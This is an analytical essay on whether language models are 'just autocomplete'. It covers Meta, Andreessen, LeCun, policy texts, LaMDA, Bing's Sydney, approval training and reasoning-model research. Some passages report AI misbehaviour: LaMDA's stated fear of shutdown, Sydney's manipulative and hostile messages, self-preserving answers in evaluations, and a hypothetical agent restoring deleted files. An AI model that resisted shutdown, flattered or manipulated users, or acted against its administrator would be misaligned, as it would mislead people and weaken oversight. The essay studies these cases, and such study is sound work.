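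Clegg also addressed her concern more directly. He said that companies were already releasing models openly all the time, and that 350 people had spent several months testing Meta's models for problems. He claimed that Llama 2 was safer than any other large language model available on the internet. These claims would be just as worth checking if the model were clever.

A company also can't recall copies of an openly released model if someone finds a year later that a modified version can do something dangerous. Deciding whether to release a model therefore requires estimating what people could make it do with further training and better tools. "Quite stupid" described the model only as it was when Meta released it. The argument also doesn't support releasing later models, which Meta was trying to make more capable.

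Fortune (2023) reported that Clegg was still playing down both the risks and the capabilities of AI in November 2023, around the time of the British government's AI summit. He recalled predictions from ten years earlier that self-driving vehicles would by then have replaced every truck driver, but America had a shortage of drivers. In July 2025, after Clegg had left Meta, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that the company would have to be careful about what it open-sourced.

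### Andreessen's toaster

The investor Marc Andreessen (2023), in *Why AI Will Save the World*, used an argument similar to the autocomplete comparison to oppose new rules. His venture capital firm, Andreessen Horowitz, finances AI companies. He describes AI as "math – code – computers", which people build, own, use and control, and considers it a category error to think that it could decide to kill anyone. AI "doesn't have goals, it doesn't want to kill you, because it's not alive", he writes, and it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

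Andreessen's argument depends on the word "because". A heat-seeking missile isn't alive either, but it works against its target without wanting anything, as the chess program does against its opponent. Andreessen could answer that somebody fired the missile, so a person is still in control, but people who worry about agentic risk doubt that owners will always be able to control what they have built. He lists human control among the facts about AI without arguing for it.

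Later that month, Andreessen called AI just a "technical development" that responds to prompts, according to Fortune (2023). That fairly described how most people used ChatGPT at the time. However, needing a prompt doesn't limit an AI agent much, because the agent gets most of its prompts from software.

In notes on a copy of Andreessen's essay, the humanities scholar Alan Jacobs pointed out a contradiction. Andreessen promises every child an AI tutor that is "infinitely patient, infinitely compassionate", but describes AI as only code when he discusses its dangers. Andreessen might reasonably reply that "patient" describes how the tutor behaves and not how it feels, but by the same reasoning an AI can behave in a hostile way without feeling any hostility.

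He makes a better point when he asks what would count as evidence for a catastrophe: "How do we know when we are getting into a danger zone?" Anyone who proposes to restrict a technology should be able to say what observation would change their mind. But the same demand applies to his own claim. If a machine can't have goals because it isn't alive, no behaviour could ever show that it has one, so no test of its behaviour could warn anyone.

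Andreessen wanted large companies and start-ups to build AI as fast as they could, and "no regulatory barriers to open source whatsoever". He thought the greatest risk was that China would achieve global dominance in AI. He agreed with many of the people he was criticising that AI will make it easier for criminals, terrorists and hostile governments to do bad things. His remedy was to enforce existing laws and to use AI for defence. Whether that would be enough depends on whether AI helps defenders or attackers more, and comparing it with a toaster doesn't help to answer that.

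### LeCun's rival programme

Yann LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist when it released Llama 2, and he shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. His technical case against language models is the most developed in the industry. According to a summary in French Tech Journal, he thinks they are useful products but will never reach human-level intelligence, because they can't predict the consequences of their actions, plan, or represent the messy physical world. He also told Gamble, in *AI for the Real World*, that "Much of human knowledge and thought has nothing to do with language".

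In talks in 2023, LeCun gave a mathematical reason to expect systems that write one token at a time to go wrong. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and no later token can bring it back, an answer of n tokens stays correct with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1%, a 500-token answer has about a 0.7% chance of staying correct.

The result depends heavily on the assumption that a model can't recover from its errors. If it corrects 99 out of every 100 later in the text, the rate of lasting errors falls to 0.01% per token, and the chance that the whole answer is correct rises to about 95%. People write similarly, making mistakes in a first draft and fixing most of them. LeCun's formula therefore shows why it is worth measuring how well a given model recovers, but it can't show in advance that the model will fail.

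LeCun's alternative is what he calls a world model. It would learn from images, video, sound and scientific data, and predict what the world will be like after an action. "You can use that for planning," he says in Brown University (2026). A robot that has to put a cup on a shelf could predict the results of several movements and carry out the one whose result best matches the goal. In JEPA, the architecture LeCun favours, the program predicts an abstract representation of the scene rather than every pixel, so it needn't predict how light will reflect off the cup.

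The machines LeCun proposes would also make predictions. He thinks the industry's systems predict the wrong thing, but he doesn't object to prediction itself, so he can't be cited for the view that a system that only predicts is harmless.

LeCun was defending his own research and, since early 2026, also a company. SBS's *Yann LeCun Launches AMI to Challenge the LLM Paradigm with World Models* (2026) reports that he left Meta to found AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) in Paris. The company has raised more than $1 billion, according to Brown University. Gamble's firm is one of its investors, so the interviewer also had a stake in the answer. None of this makes LeCun wrong, and he held these views long before he founded the company. But he now stands to gain if investors lose faith in language models, while OpenAI has the opposite interest.

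LeCun has long rejected warnings of catastrophe. In 2024 he told the Wall Street Journal that the idea that AI threatens humanity's existence was "complete B.S." In April 2026, according to Brown University, he used the same expression about an industry that had invested hundreds of billions of dollars in the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence. His view that language models are a dead end is not an argument that AI is safe, because he expects other machines to succeed where they fail, and he is trying to build machines that can plan. He believes that engineers can keep such machines under control by giving them objectives and guardrails. The limits of text prediction don't support that belief, which is about the design of future systems.

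Yann LeCun's criticism of language models can also be a reason for alarm. At Davos in January 2026 he called agents built on them "a recipe for disaster", according to *Yann LeCun* on Stellar Moments, a site that summarises interviews and is less reliable than a transcript. The remark would fit his view that language models can't predict the consequences of their actions, which would make them poorly suited to work as agents.

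Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind took a similar position at the same meeting, saying that today's systems are "nowhere near" human-level general intelligence, as Fortune (2026) reports. Yet he had signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. He and LeCun can agree that language models are far from human intelligence and still disagree about the danger, because the danger also depends on how AI develops from here and on how much harm a system can do before it matches people at everything.

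### Hearings, reports and laws

In written testimony to the US Senate in May 2023, Altman called his company's language models "large-scale statistical prediction machines" and likened them to the auto-complete on a phone or in an email program, but on a much larger and more complex scale. At the hearing he still argued for regulation because of what future models might be able to do. He proposed an agency to license the most capable models, and safety tests that would check, for instance, whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers.

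The British government took a similar approach in its discussion paper on frontier AI, published before its summit that autumn. Officials explained that a language model learns by reading huge numbers of documents and predicting what word comes next. They then discussed misuse, harm to society and loss of control, and presented the last as a disputed possibility that called for more research. Bengio and colleagues later did much the same in the *International AI Safety Report*, written for a group of governments.

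A committee of the House of Lords was more sceptical in its February 2024 report on large language models. It thought existential risks were almost certain not to materialise within three years, and highly likely not to within ten. It wanted ministers to pay more attention to nearer risks and to the opportunities. A legislator who thinks a chatbot is just autocomplete might recommend something similar, but the committee based its recommendation on a forecast. If predicting the next word were inherently harmless, it would remain so, and the committee would have had no reason to specify time periods.

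Legislators writing rules for the most advanced models have mostly defined them by their size or by what they can do. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has capabilities that create systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. California's 2025 law on frontier models covers the risk that a model will contribute to an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage, for example by giving expert help with a biological weapon or by evading the control of its developer or user. Neither law exempts models that produce their output by predicting tokens.

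A similar description influenced an American court's decision about free speech in May 2025. Megan Garcia had sued Character Technologies, a company that offers chatbots with invented personalities, over the suicide of her 14-year-old son. The company argued that the constitutional protection of speech covered what its chatbot wrote. Judge Anne Conway would not accept this at that stage of the case, writing that the company had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM are speech".

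Her phrase resembles the "stitching together" in the 2021 definition of a stochastic parrot, and it helped the case against the company go forward. Bender and her co-authors had wanted people to hold the builders of such systems responsible, and in this case the lack of a speaker behind the words made that easier. An official can therefore regard a chatbot's output as strung-together words without thinking the chatbot is harmless.

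These examples are prominent, but they can't show how often officials dismiss the risks because they think chatbots are only autocomplete. A legislator might vote against a safety bill for that reason and never say so on the record.

### Human-like verbs in policy texts

Some policy analysts worry that officials describe software too much like a person. *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, says that headlines about AI systems that "lie" or "scheme" can suggest agency where there is none. Legislation has also used similar language, describing tools that "make" important decisions.

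Suppose an agency uses software to score applications for a benefit, and an official stops paying everyone who scores below 40. The phrase "the AI decided" in a law would hide at least two human choices: somebody set the threshold at 40, and somebody agreed to act on the score without checking it. An applicant who wants to appeal needs to know who made those choices. Brookings recommends that laws keep the word "decide" for people and institutions and use verbs such as "classify", "score" and "rank" for software. An agency could say which contractor runs a face-matching program, who developed it, and what training data and threshold it uses, instead of writing that AI verifies identity.

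Precise wording also helps when a government buys software. A contract for a system that can "see an apple" lets the supplier decide what counts as success. A useful contract would state the lighting and image quality the system must handle, how often it must be right, and which errors are tolerable. Brookings also recommends asking whether a chatbot needs a human-like design. It points to new laws in California and New York that require companies to tell users when they are dealing with a simulated persona.

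This advice holds up whether or not language models understand anything. But Brookings goes further and states that the models produce "the next most likely output or action" and have no intent or understanding. It also describes the idea that AI systems are beyond human control as a public misconception. That may be right about most products now on sale, but it needs evidence from tests of how particular systems behave when people try to stop or correct them.

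Brookings's claim that people choose a system's training data and uses is better supported than its claim that they design its weights, or parameters. When the CBS interviewer told Hinton that people had designed these systems, he disagreed. He said that people designed the learning algorithm, and that when it interacts with data, it produces complicated networks that nobody fully understands. A company can be responsible for a product whose behaviour it didn't foresee, as a carmaker is responsible for brakes that fail in unexpected weather. But a regulator who assumes that engineers chose everything the product does may not think to look for unintended behaviour.

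Plain verbs are enough to describe such behaviour. If an agent kept restoring files that an administrator had deleted, the company could report that and name the employee who had given the agent access to the second computer. The regulator would then know what happened and whom to question.

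## What changed when text predictors became chat assistants?

When chatbots began producing sentences about their own feelings, engineers and journalists used the autocomplete comparison to reassure people. They did this in June 2022, after a Google engineer claimed that one of the company's chatbots was sentient, and in February 2023, after Microsoft's new search assistant generated messages declaring love for a newspaper columnist. The comparison was a good answer to people who thought these programs had feelings, but it was much less useful for predicting how the programs would behave.

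### LaMDA

In autumn 2021 Blake Lemoine, who worked in Google's Responsible AI organisation, began testing the chatbot LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications) for discriminatory language and hate speech. Tiku (2022) describes in the Washington Post report *The Google engineer who thinks the company's AI has come to life* how he pressed further after reading the chatbot's remarks about its rights and personhood. When he asked what it was afraid of, the answer was "a very deep fear of being turned off", which would be "exactly like death for me". Lemoine presented the conversations to Google as evidence of sentience. Two senior managers investigated his claims and dismissed them. He went public after Google put him on paid leave for breaking its confidentiality policy.

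Google spokesperson Brian Gabriel said there was no evidence that LaMDA was sentient and "lots of evidence against it". He said such systems imitate the kinds of exchanges found in millions of sentences. Marcus wrote in *Nonsense on Stilts* that there was "nothing to see here whatsoever". He called LaMDA "a spreadsheet for words" and likened it to people who play Scrabble in a foreign language, using words to score points without knowing what they mean.

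The appeal to text prediction weakens Lemoine's evidence. If a colleague writes that she is afraid of dying, we normally have reason to believe her. But LaMDA had learned from a vast amount of text by people who fear death, so it could produce the same sentence whether or not it felt anything. Tiku's session with the chatbot also weakens his evidence. When she asked whether it ever thought of itself as a person, it replied that it didn't and that it was "an AI-powered dialog agent". Lemoine told her that LaMDA had given her the answer she wanted to hear, but if so, it could have done the same with him.

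However, removing the evidence for a claim doesn't disprove it. Marcus defined sentience as being aware of yourself in the world and said that LaMDA "simply isn't", which is plausible, but he would need a theory of consciousness to prove it. Lemoine said that no scientific framework exists for settling such questions, according to Junkee's *No, Google’s Chatbot Isn’t Sentient, We’re Just Idiots*. If so, he had no scientific grounds for his own claim either. He told Tiku that he had concluded, as a priest, that LaMDA was a person.

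When Marcus described LaMDA as "predicting what words best fit a given context", he also left out what developers did after training it on web pages. They "instructed" it to hold human-like conversations, as the essay *Do large language models understand us?* puts it. According to Google's January 2022 paper on LaMDA, people rated its replies and the system learned to predict the ratings. It then wrote several candidate replies, discarded those with poor safety scores and chose the best of the rest. When Lemoine tried to make LaMDA adopt the personality of a murderer, Google's restrictions meant he got only an actor who had played one on television. The statistics of text alone are unlikely to explain this, because crime fiction is full of murderers.

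### Sydney

Microsoft added a chat feature to its search engine, Bing, in February 2023, using technology from OpenAI. In a New York Times column, *A Conversation With Bing’s Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*, Roose (2023) describes talking to it for two hours on Valentine's Day. He asked about its "shadow self", the psychologist Carl Jung's term for the part of a personality that people repress. The chatbot replied in part, "I want to be free", and in response to further questions it mentioned hacking computers and spreading misinformation. Later it gave its name as Sydney, Microsoft's internal code name for it, told Roose that it loved him and insisted that he was unhappily married. When he asked for help buying a rake, it gave him advice and links, then returned to the subject of love.

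Other users had hostile conversations with the chatbot. It called a German student, Marvin von Hagen, "a threat to my security and privacy", according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. In another exchange that users posted, it insisted that the year was still 2022 and told the person who corrected it, "You have been a bad user. I have been a good Bing."

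Journalists and academics again explained that the program only predicts text. Document Journal (2023) quoted Chloe Xiang of Vice, who called such models "effectively fancy autocomplete programs". Axios' *The debate over sentient machines* (2023) summarised the physicist Stephen Wolfram's account of ChatGPT as "just adding one word at a time". In The Star's *Angry Bing chatbot just mimicking humans, say experts* (2023), the computer scientist Graham Neubig said that Bing was mimicking conversations it had seen online.

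Roose already knew this. He had rolled his eyes at Lemoine, and he wrote that the models are "simply guessing at which answers might be most appropriate in a given context". He also told readers that Bing could talk about hacking but couldn't do it. He worried that such systems might learn to persuade people to do harmful things, which they could do without having feelings.

Sydney's declarations of love were no better evidence of love than LaMDA's answer was of fear. But ChatGPT, which OpenAI had released about ten weeks earlier, also added one word at a time, and it was not known for telling users to leave their spouses. Since that description fits both programs equally well, it can't explain why they behaved differently. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose that he did not know why Bing had declared its love.

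People who looked at the details of the conversations gave more useful explanations. Microsoft's blog post *The new Bing & Edge* reported that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the model could become confused about which question it was answering and sometimes took on the user's tone. McGregor (2023), in *How to Understand Large Language Models through Improv*, compared it to an improv actor, who accepts whatever premise a partner offers and builds on it. Roose had offered the premise that the model had a dark hidden self. In this role-play reading, the apparent motives belong to a character that the model is continuing from its training text.

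These explanations involve the prompt and the length of the chat as well as text prediction. Every message becomes part of the passage that the model continues, so after a dozen declarations of love another one is quite probable. This may be why the question about the rake interrupted Sydney only briefly. It also suggests keeping chats short. Microsoft limited conversations to five turns, according to Axios, and then raised the limit to six, according to a later Microsoft post.

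A commenter on the LessWrong post *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* offered another explanation, arguing that Microsoft had tuned the model on sample dialogues but skipped the training on human approval that ChatGPT went through. He later wrote that this had been confirmed, citing a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had warned Microsoft the model needed more training. The warning fits his theory but doesn't show which kind of training was missing.

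Microsoft also had a chance to notice the problem before the launch. The thread quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who worked on Bing, as saying that Sydney had run for a year in several markets, mostly India and Indonesia, with "literally zero negative feedback of this type". But Fortune (2023) reported that Sydney had rattled users months before the launch.

Marcus called the new chatbot "autocomplete on steroids" in the Washington Post's report. Eight months earlier, he had used the comparison with autocomplete to argue that there was nothing to see. Now he warned that these systems are black boxes, that nobody knows how to impose adequate guardrails on them, and that companies were using the public as subjects in an experiment. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic who had worked on GPT-3 at OpenAI, made a related point in the same report. OpenAI knew that GPT-3 predicted tokens but couldn't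 list everything it could do. Amodei said the company learned from a user's tweet that the model could make websites, and he worried that a developer could build a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it.

### From the likeliest continuation to the preferred reply

ChatGPT's developers trained it on people's rankings of its replies, as Ouyang and colleagues had done with GPT-3. This method trains a model to produce the reply that people, or a reward model that imitates them, would prefer, rather than the text most likely to come next.

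A common version of the method rewards a model for replies that score well and penalises it for moving far from its earlier probabilities. If training found the best possible balance between the two, the new probability of a reply y would be

p_new(y) = p_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where r(y) is the reply's score, β sets how heavily the method penalises change, and Z is whatever number makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Real training only approximates this.

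Suppose someone types "who was the president in 1880" and only three kinds of text could follow. The numbers are invented, and β is 1.

| What follows | Old probability | Score r | Old probability × exp(r) | New probability |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| More text about some president | 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| Another quiz question | 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.05 |
| "Rutherford B. Hayes." | 0.10 | 4 | 5.46 | 0.86 |

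The correct answer was the least likely continuation and is now the most likely, but the old probability still matters because the formula multiplies by it. If the old model had given "Rutherford B. Hayes." a probability of zero, no score could have raised it. Here, training on approval makes the model state a fact it had already learned from text.

The model still produces its output one token at a time, and the software that draws the tokens has not changed. To make "Rutherford B. Hayes." more probable, training has to raise the probability of "Rutherford" after the question, then of "B." after "Rutherford", and so on.

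People's approval is an imperfect guide to truth and safety. If raters like flattery, training on their approval makes flattery more probable. It is also unclear whether such training removes the tendencies people saw in Sydney. Readers of *Bing chat is blatantly aggressively misaligned* argued about this using Anthropic's paper *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*. One noted that models with more approval training expressed more desire for self-preservation when they wrote as an assistant character. Another pointed out that larger models chose self-preserving answers about 60% of the time even before such training, where chance would give 50%. These were answers to questions, not actions, but they suggest the tendency comes partly from the base model.

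### Harper and Piper

The older description remained in use after chat assistants arrived. In *What happens when people don't understand how AI works* (The Atlantic, June 2025), Tyler Austin Harper wrote about the dangers of "AI illiteracy". He argued that language models write without thinking, by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". He wrote that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything and aren't smart in any recognisably human sense.

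jsr6720, in *AI and the man behind the curtain*, a blog post, quotes this passage and says that the idea of statistically chained words is an oversimplification that still gets at the heart of the matter. The blogger goes on to warn that the machine "is trained to reinforce your sentiment". That is a sensible warning, but it describes training on approval. Guessing which word usually follows another would not by itself make a program agree with its user.

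The journalist Kelsey Piper attacked Harper's description in The Argument in 2026. She installed the base version of GPT-2 on her laptop and typed "who was the president in 1880". GPT-2 continued the text as if it were part of a sentence in a history book, adding "and the first president ever to resign under fire" and other invented details. When she added "answer in iambic pentameter", it produced a story about a Mrs Taylor who buried the old question among some documents. A current assistant wrote her a poem that named Rutherford B. Hayes. The poem was a poor attempt at what she had asked for, but few if any texts on the internet show someone making that request and another person fulfilling it.

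Piper called the claim that AI only predicts the next word "highbrow misinformation". The term comes from Joseph Heath, who used it for climate change claims that circulate among well-informed readers and are rarely technically false but always misleading. Piper also accused Harper of ordinary misinformation, saying that his sentence is simply false about products like ChatGPT.

Piper's demonstration shows clearly what a base model does with a question. It is less clear how much of the contrast comes from training on approval, because GPT-2 dates from 2019, is tiny by current standards and, as she admits, is a very weak text predictor. A fairer test would compare a large base model with the assistant made from it. Such a base model might well name Hayes if the prompt looked like a quiz with the earlier answers filled in, since GPT-3 could already answer questions in that format.

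The best reply came from a commenter on Piper's article, who wrote that all language models predict the next token at every stage and that fine-tuning only shifts the distribution. The commenter added that the hidden instructions companies place before a user's message shift it further, but that "almost all the information in the LLM is embedded in the base model." On this view, companies work hard to make the output sound like a character speaking, and the illusion lasts until someone tricks the model into breaking its rules.

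Scott Alexander answered such readers in Astral Codex Ten. He accepted that next-token prediction shapes these models but denied that this sets them apart from people. Many neuroscientists think that the brain learns by constantly predicting what it will sense next. A child may learn to add partly by predicting what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", but ends up actually adding. Alexander calls the parallel close but not exact, and his argument doesn't explain what training on approval adds.

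### Which claims conflict?

The reader and Piper can both be right about where a model's abilities come from. The prompts that Ouyang and colleagues used to turn GPT-3 into an assistant were far too few to teach it history, so the fact about Hayes must come from the base model. The habit of answering the question comes mostly from later training. But Piper overstates the role of that training when she attributes almost all of the intelligent behaviour we see to it, because GPT-3 could add numbers without it. The reader makes too little of the shift in the distribution by treating it as a detail, since in the table above it determines whether the user gets an answer.

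They also agree about the output, though they seem to disagree. Harper's phrase "likely to follow" is false of an assistant, as Piper says, if it means likely in the text that people have written. It is true if it means likely according to the model's own probabilities, but then it would be true of any program that draws its output from a list of probabilities, however it arrived at them. The word "predictor" has a similar problem. In base training, the model predicts a real next token and can be right or wrong. When an assistant replies to a new question, nobody has written the reply yet, so there is nothing for the prediction to match.

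Another of Piper's arguments fails for the same reason. She points out that an assistant will write very surprising text on request, and asks how it could do so if it could only produce the most likely token. But once somebody has asked for surprising text, the model itself gives surprising text a higher probability. Her example refutes only the view that an assistant writes whatever is most common on the internet.

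Harper and Piper disagree about whether the models think and whether they are smart in any human sense. Knowing how a model was trained doesn't settle this, because a system trained only to predict might have to think in order to predict well, and one trained on approval might get it with stock phrases. Piper therefore also appeals to results. She writes that, for almost any task on a computer, the best way to predict Claude's behaviour is to ask what a very smart, very motivated person would do. Another reader thought this exaggerated and asked whether she would give Claude a credit card and let it book her flights. People can test Piper's rule task by task, but Harper would have to say what a model must do to count as understanding before anyone could test his "cannot" and "will not".

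Piper is partly right that the description misleads people. Someone who believed it literally would expect an assistant to treat a request for a poem as GPT-2 did. But she offers no evidence of what Harper's readers came to believe, and she concedes too much to him about risk when she writes that the description, if true, would be grounds to "breezily dismiss" warnings that AI might act against people's interests. Even if it were true, it wouldn't justify dismissing those warnings, because a chess program that only predicts moves can still beat its owner.

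Piper suggests it is more accurate to say that assistants interpret a text and find the response their creators would most approve of. She remarks that this description is less catchy and less reassuring. A rater who can't tell a right answer from one that only looks right will reward the model for both.

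## What did reasoning models do to the dispute?

Companies train reasoning models largely on problems whose answers a computer can check, so the training rewards replies for being correct rather than persuasive. These models undermined several versions of the claim that language models only parrot text, but they also failed in new ways that critics could cite.

### Reward for correct answers

OpenAI released an early version of its first reasoning model, o1, on 12 September 2024. OpenAI says in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that it used reinforcement learning to improve the model's "chain of thought", the working it writes before an answer. On the 2024 AIME, a fifteen-question exam for strong American high school students, o1 averaged 74%, compared with 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. Its accuracy rose with more of this training and with more time spent on each problem. OpenAI did not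 explain the training in detail and showed users only a summary of the working.

The Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company's researchers trained a base model into one called R1-Zero without showing it any worked solutions. The model wrote 16 attempts at each question. A program rewarded an attempt for a correct final answer and for putting the working and the answer in the right places, but did not assess the content of the working.

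The training algorithm then compared each attempt with the others in its group. If attempt i earned the reward rᵢ, its score was

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Ignoring the reward for layout, if 4 of the 16 attempts are correct and earn 1 while the rest earn 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so a correct attempt scores about 1.7 and a wrong one about −0.6. Training makes every token of the correct attempts more probable, including the working, and the tokens of the wrong attempts less probable. If all 16 attempts are wrong, none is better than average, so the model has no success to learn from.

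R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions, making 16 attempts at each question, or more than five million in all. Its accuracy on the AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its written working grew to hundreds or thousands of tokens, and the model began to check its steps and try other approaches. In the middle of one algebra problem it wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here."

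This training no longer rewards imitation of text. R1-Zero had no human-written reasoning to match at this stage, and it could earn the full reward by reaching the answer in a way nobody had ever written down. It sometimes mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of reasoning without losing any reward, because the program checked only the answer and the layout.

Reasoning models still depended heavily on imitation. R1-Zero began as a base model trained on text, and its reward training penalized large departures from its earlier probabilities. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning, more training on selected responses, and training on preferences. Yue and colleagues at Tsinghua University reported in 2025 that base models, given enough tries at each problem, could solve at least as many problems as their reward-trained versions. This suggests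 that reward training mostly makes a model more reliable at tasks it could already do occasionally.

That finding supports the claim that a reasoning model's abilities come from text. It is less reassuring about what the model can do, because a system that solves a problem nearly every time is much more useful to a student or a criminal than one that solves it once in two hundred tries.

Bender could also reply that the new training never involves meaning, since the program only compares one string of digits with another. She would be right about the program, but anyone who claims that the models stitch together pieces of text they have seen now has to explain how a model more than quadrupled its score without seeing a worked solution in that training.

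### What researchers found inside

Researchers have also examined how models arrive at their answers, as Li and colleagues did with Othello in 2022, two years before o1. Their model, Othello-GPT, learned from 20 million games of random legal moves, and its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time. To find out whether it had memorised games, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. That version's top prediction was illegal 0.02% of the time.

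Researchers used small networks called probes to read the board from Othello-GPT's internal numbers. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time, compared with about 26% for probes of an untrained network. When the researchers changed those numbers to represent a board with one disc flipped, the model's predictions for the altered board averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if it had ignored the change. The method worked just as well for positions that no legal game can reach, where the model can't have copied its responses from any game.

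Simple probes had done poorly in this study, with error rates above 20%. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that such probes do well when trained to detect whether a disc belongs to the player about to move, rather than whether it is black or white. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, repeated the test with seven language models, including Llama 2, and reported up to 99% accuracy in recovering the board.

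*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that favours the critics. They trained a transformer to predict the positions of planets in simulated solar systems, and it did so accurately even for systems it hadn't seen. Johannes Kepler could also predict planets' positions, by describing their orbits as ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the orbits with a law of gravity that applies to much else. To test whether their model had learned anything like Newton's law, they trained it a little further on a small set of examples of the forces acting on planets. A model that had learned the law should have been able to generalise from those examples. Theirs predicted the forces badly, and the formulas that best fitted its predictions made no physical sense and changed with the data.

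They also tested models trained on Othello. When such a model had to learn a new task from a little data, it tended to rely on which moves were legal next rather than on the whole board, so it could treat different boards alike if they allowed the same moves.

The Othello results are compatible. David Bau, who worked on the 2022 study, says in Persuasion's *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that the main questions in research on a network are what information it contains and what information it uses. Othello-GPT contains information about the state of the board and uses it to predict moves, but a model can contain such information and still use a cruder method on a new task. Both studies used small programs trained on a single subject, so neither establishes how a large language model uses the physics in its training text.

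In March 2025 Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of its commercial model Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". They found that the model represented the word "rabbit" before it wrote any of that line. When they suppressed this representation, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". When they inserted a representation of "green", it wrote a line that led up to "green".

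Claude 3.5 Haiku was not a reasoning model, and it produced each of these lines one token at a time. The experiment therefore shows that a model that outputs one word at a time can prepare for a later one. It also provides some of the evidence of internal planning that the commenter on chess programs was looking for. But a line of verse requires planning less than a dozen words ahead, and Anthropic said its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts it tried.

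### The Tower of Hanoi

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which became the critics' favourite evidence against reasoning models. The researchers thought mathematics exams were a poor test because models might have seen similar questions in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could adjust. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, never putting a larger disc on a smaller one.

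On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely once the puzzles passed a certain size. As the puzzles neared that size, the reasoning models wrote out less reasoning, although they had room for more. Giving them the procedure for solving the Tower of Hanoi barely helped. Marcus asked in a headline whether this was a "knockout blow" for language models. He had argued since the 1990s that neural networks do well on cases like those in their training but break down on other cases.

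The reply that attracted the most attention came from Alex Lawsen of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, who listed the model Claude as his co-author. He pointed out that a full solution to a large Tower of Hanoi is longer than the text a model may produce, and that some of Apple's river-crossing puzzles had no solution. In these puzzles, pairs of people have to cross a river without certain combinations ever being left together, which is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people. Apple had scored the models as failing the impossible ones. Lawsen later said that he had written the reply as a joke and that it contained mistakes, but he was right about the impossible puzzles.

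The limit on length explains less. A tower of n discs takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The figures in the table are based on an assumed ten tokens per move. The last column is for a hypothetical model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time and never corrects a mistake.

| Discs | Moves | Tokens needed | Chance of no mistake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 97% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 77% |
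| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 36% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | 2% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | practically 0 |

Apple allowed 64,000 tokens, which is too few for a fifteen-disc solution but enough for a ten-disc solution with a good deal of working. The models were already failing at about ten discs. A small, constant error rate may also explain part of the collapse, as the last column shows. As in LeCun's formula, such a rate makes complete solutions much rarer as the puzzle gets longer, so the steep fall alone doesn't show that a model's reasoning suddenly fails at some level of difficulty.

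A replication in July 2025, *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, supported each side of the dispute on a different puzzle. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues had a model solve the Tower of Hanoi in stages, so that length was less of an obstacle, but it still had trouble at around eight discs. When they restricted the river-crossing test to puzzles that have a solution, the model easily handled more than 100 pairs. However, that many pairs can cross only if the boat holds at least four people, and then the same short routine works for any number of pairs, which makes the result less impressive.

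In November 2025, Meyerson and colleagues used a language model to solve the Tower of Hanoi with twenty discs, which takes more than a million moves, without a mistake. They split the task into single moves, gave the model the rule for choosing each one, and took a vote among several answers. Because the researchers supplied the strategy, the result doesn't show that the model could have worked it out itself. But it does show that a model's failure on its own is a poor guide to what people can build with it.

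*The Illusion of Thinking* remains a useful warning against letting the models it tested carry out a thousand steps unchecked. It doesn't show that the models were only imitating reasoning, since a person who understands the Tower of Hanoi perfectly would probably also make a mistake somewhere in 1,023 moves.

### Proofs that nobody had written

Research mathematics avoids some of these problems, because a model can't find the answer to an open question in its training text. In January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and a system called Aristotle produced a proof for a problem that the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős had posed. The proof passed a check in Lean, a program that verifies every step. People still had to work out what Erdős had meant, because his wording allowed trivial solutions.

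In February 2026 a group of mathematicians published First Proof, ten questions from their own research. They had solved the questions but kept the answers encrypted for about a week to give AI developers time to try. OpenAI submitted attempts by an unreleased model and at first considered six of them likely to be correct. After reading comments by the organisers and other mathematicians, it concluded that one of the six was wrong but still thought the other five had a high chance of being right. OpenAI's staff had chosen among several attempts at some questions and had sometimes suggested that the model try again.

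Most such announcements have this problem. Anyone can check an AIME answer against the answer key, but a specialist may need days to read a proof, and a wrong proof can be as polished as a right one. A claim that only the company has checked should count for much less than a proof that Lean or independent experts have accepted.

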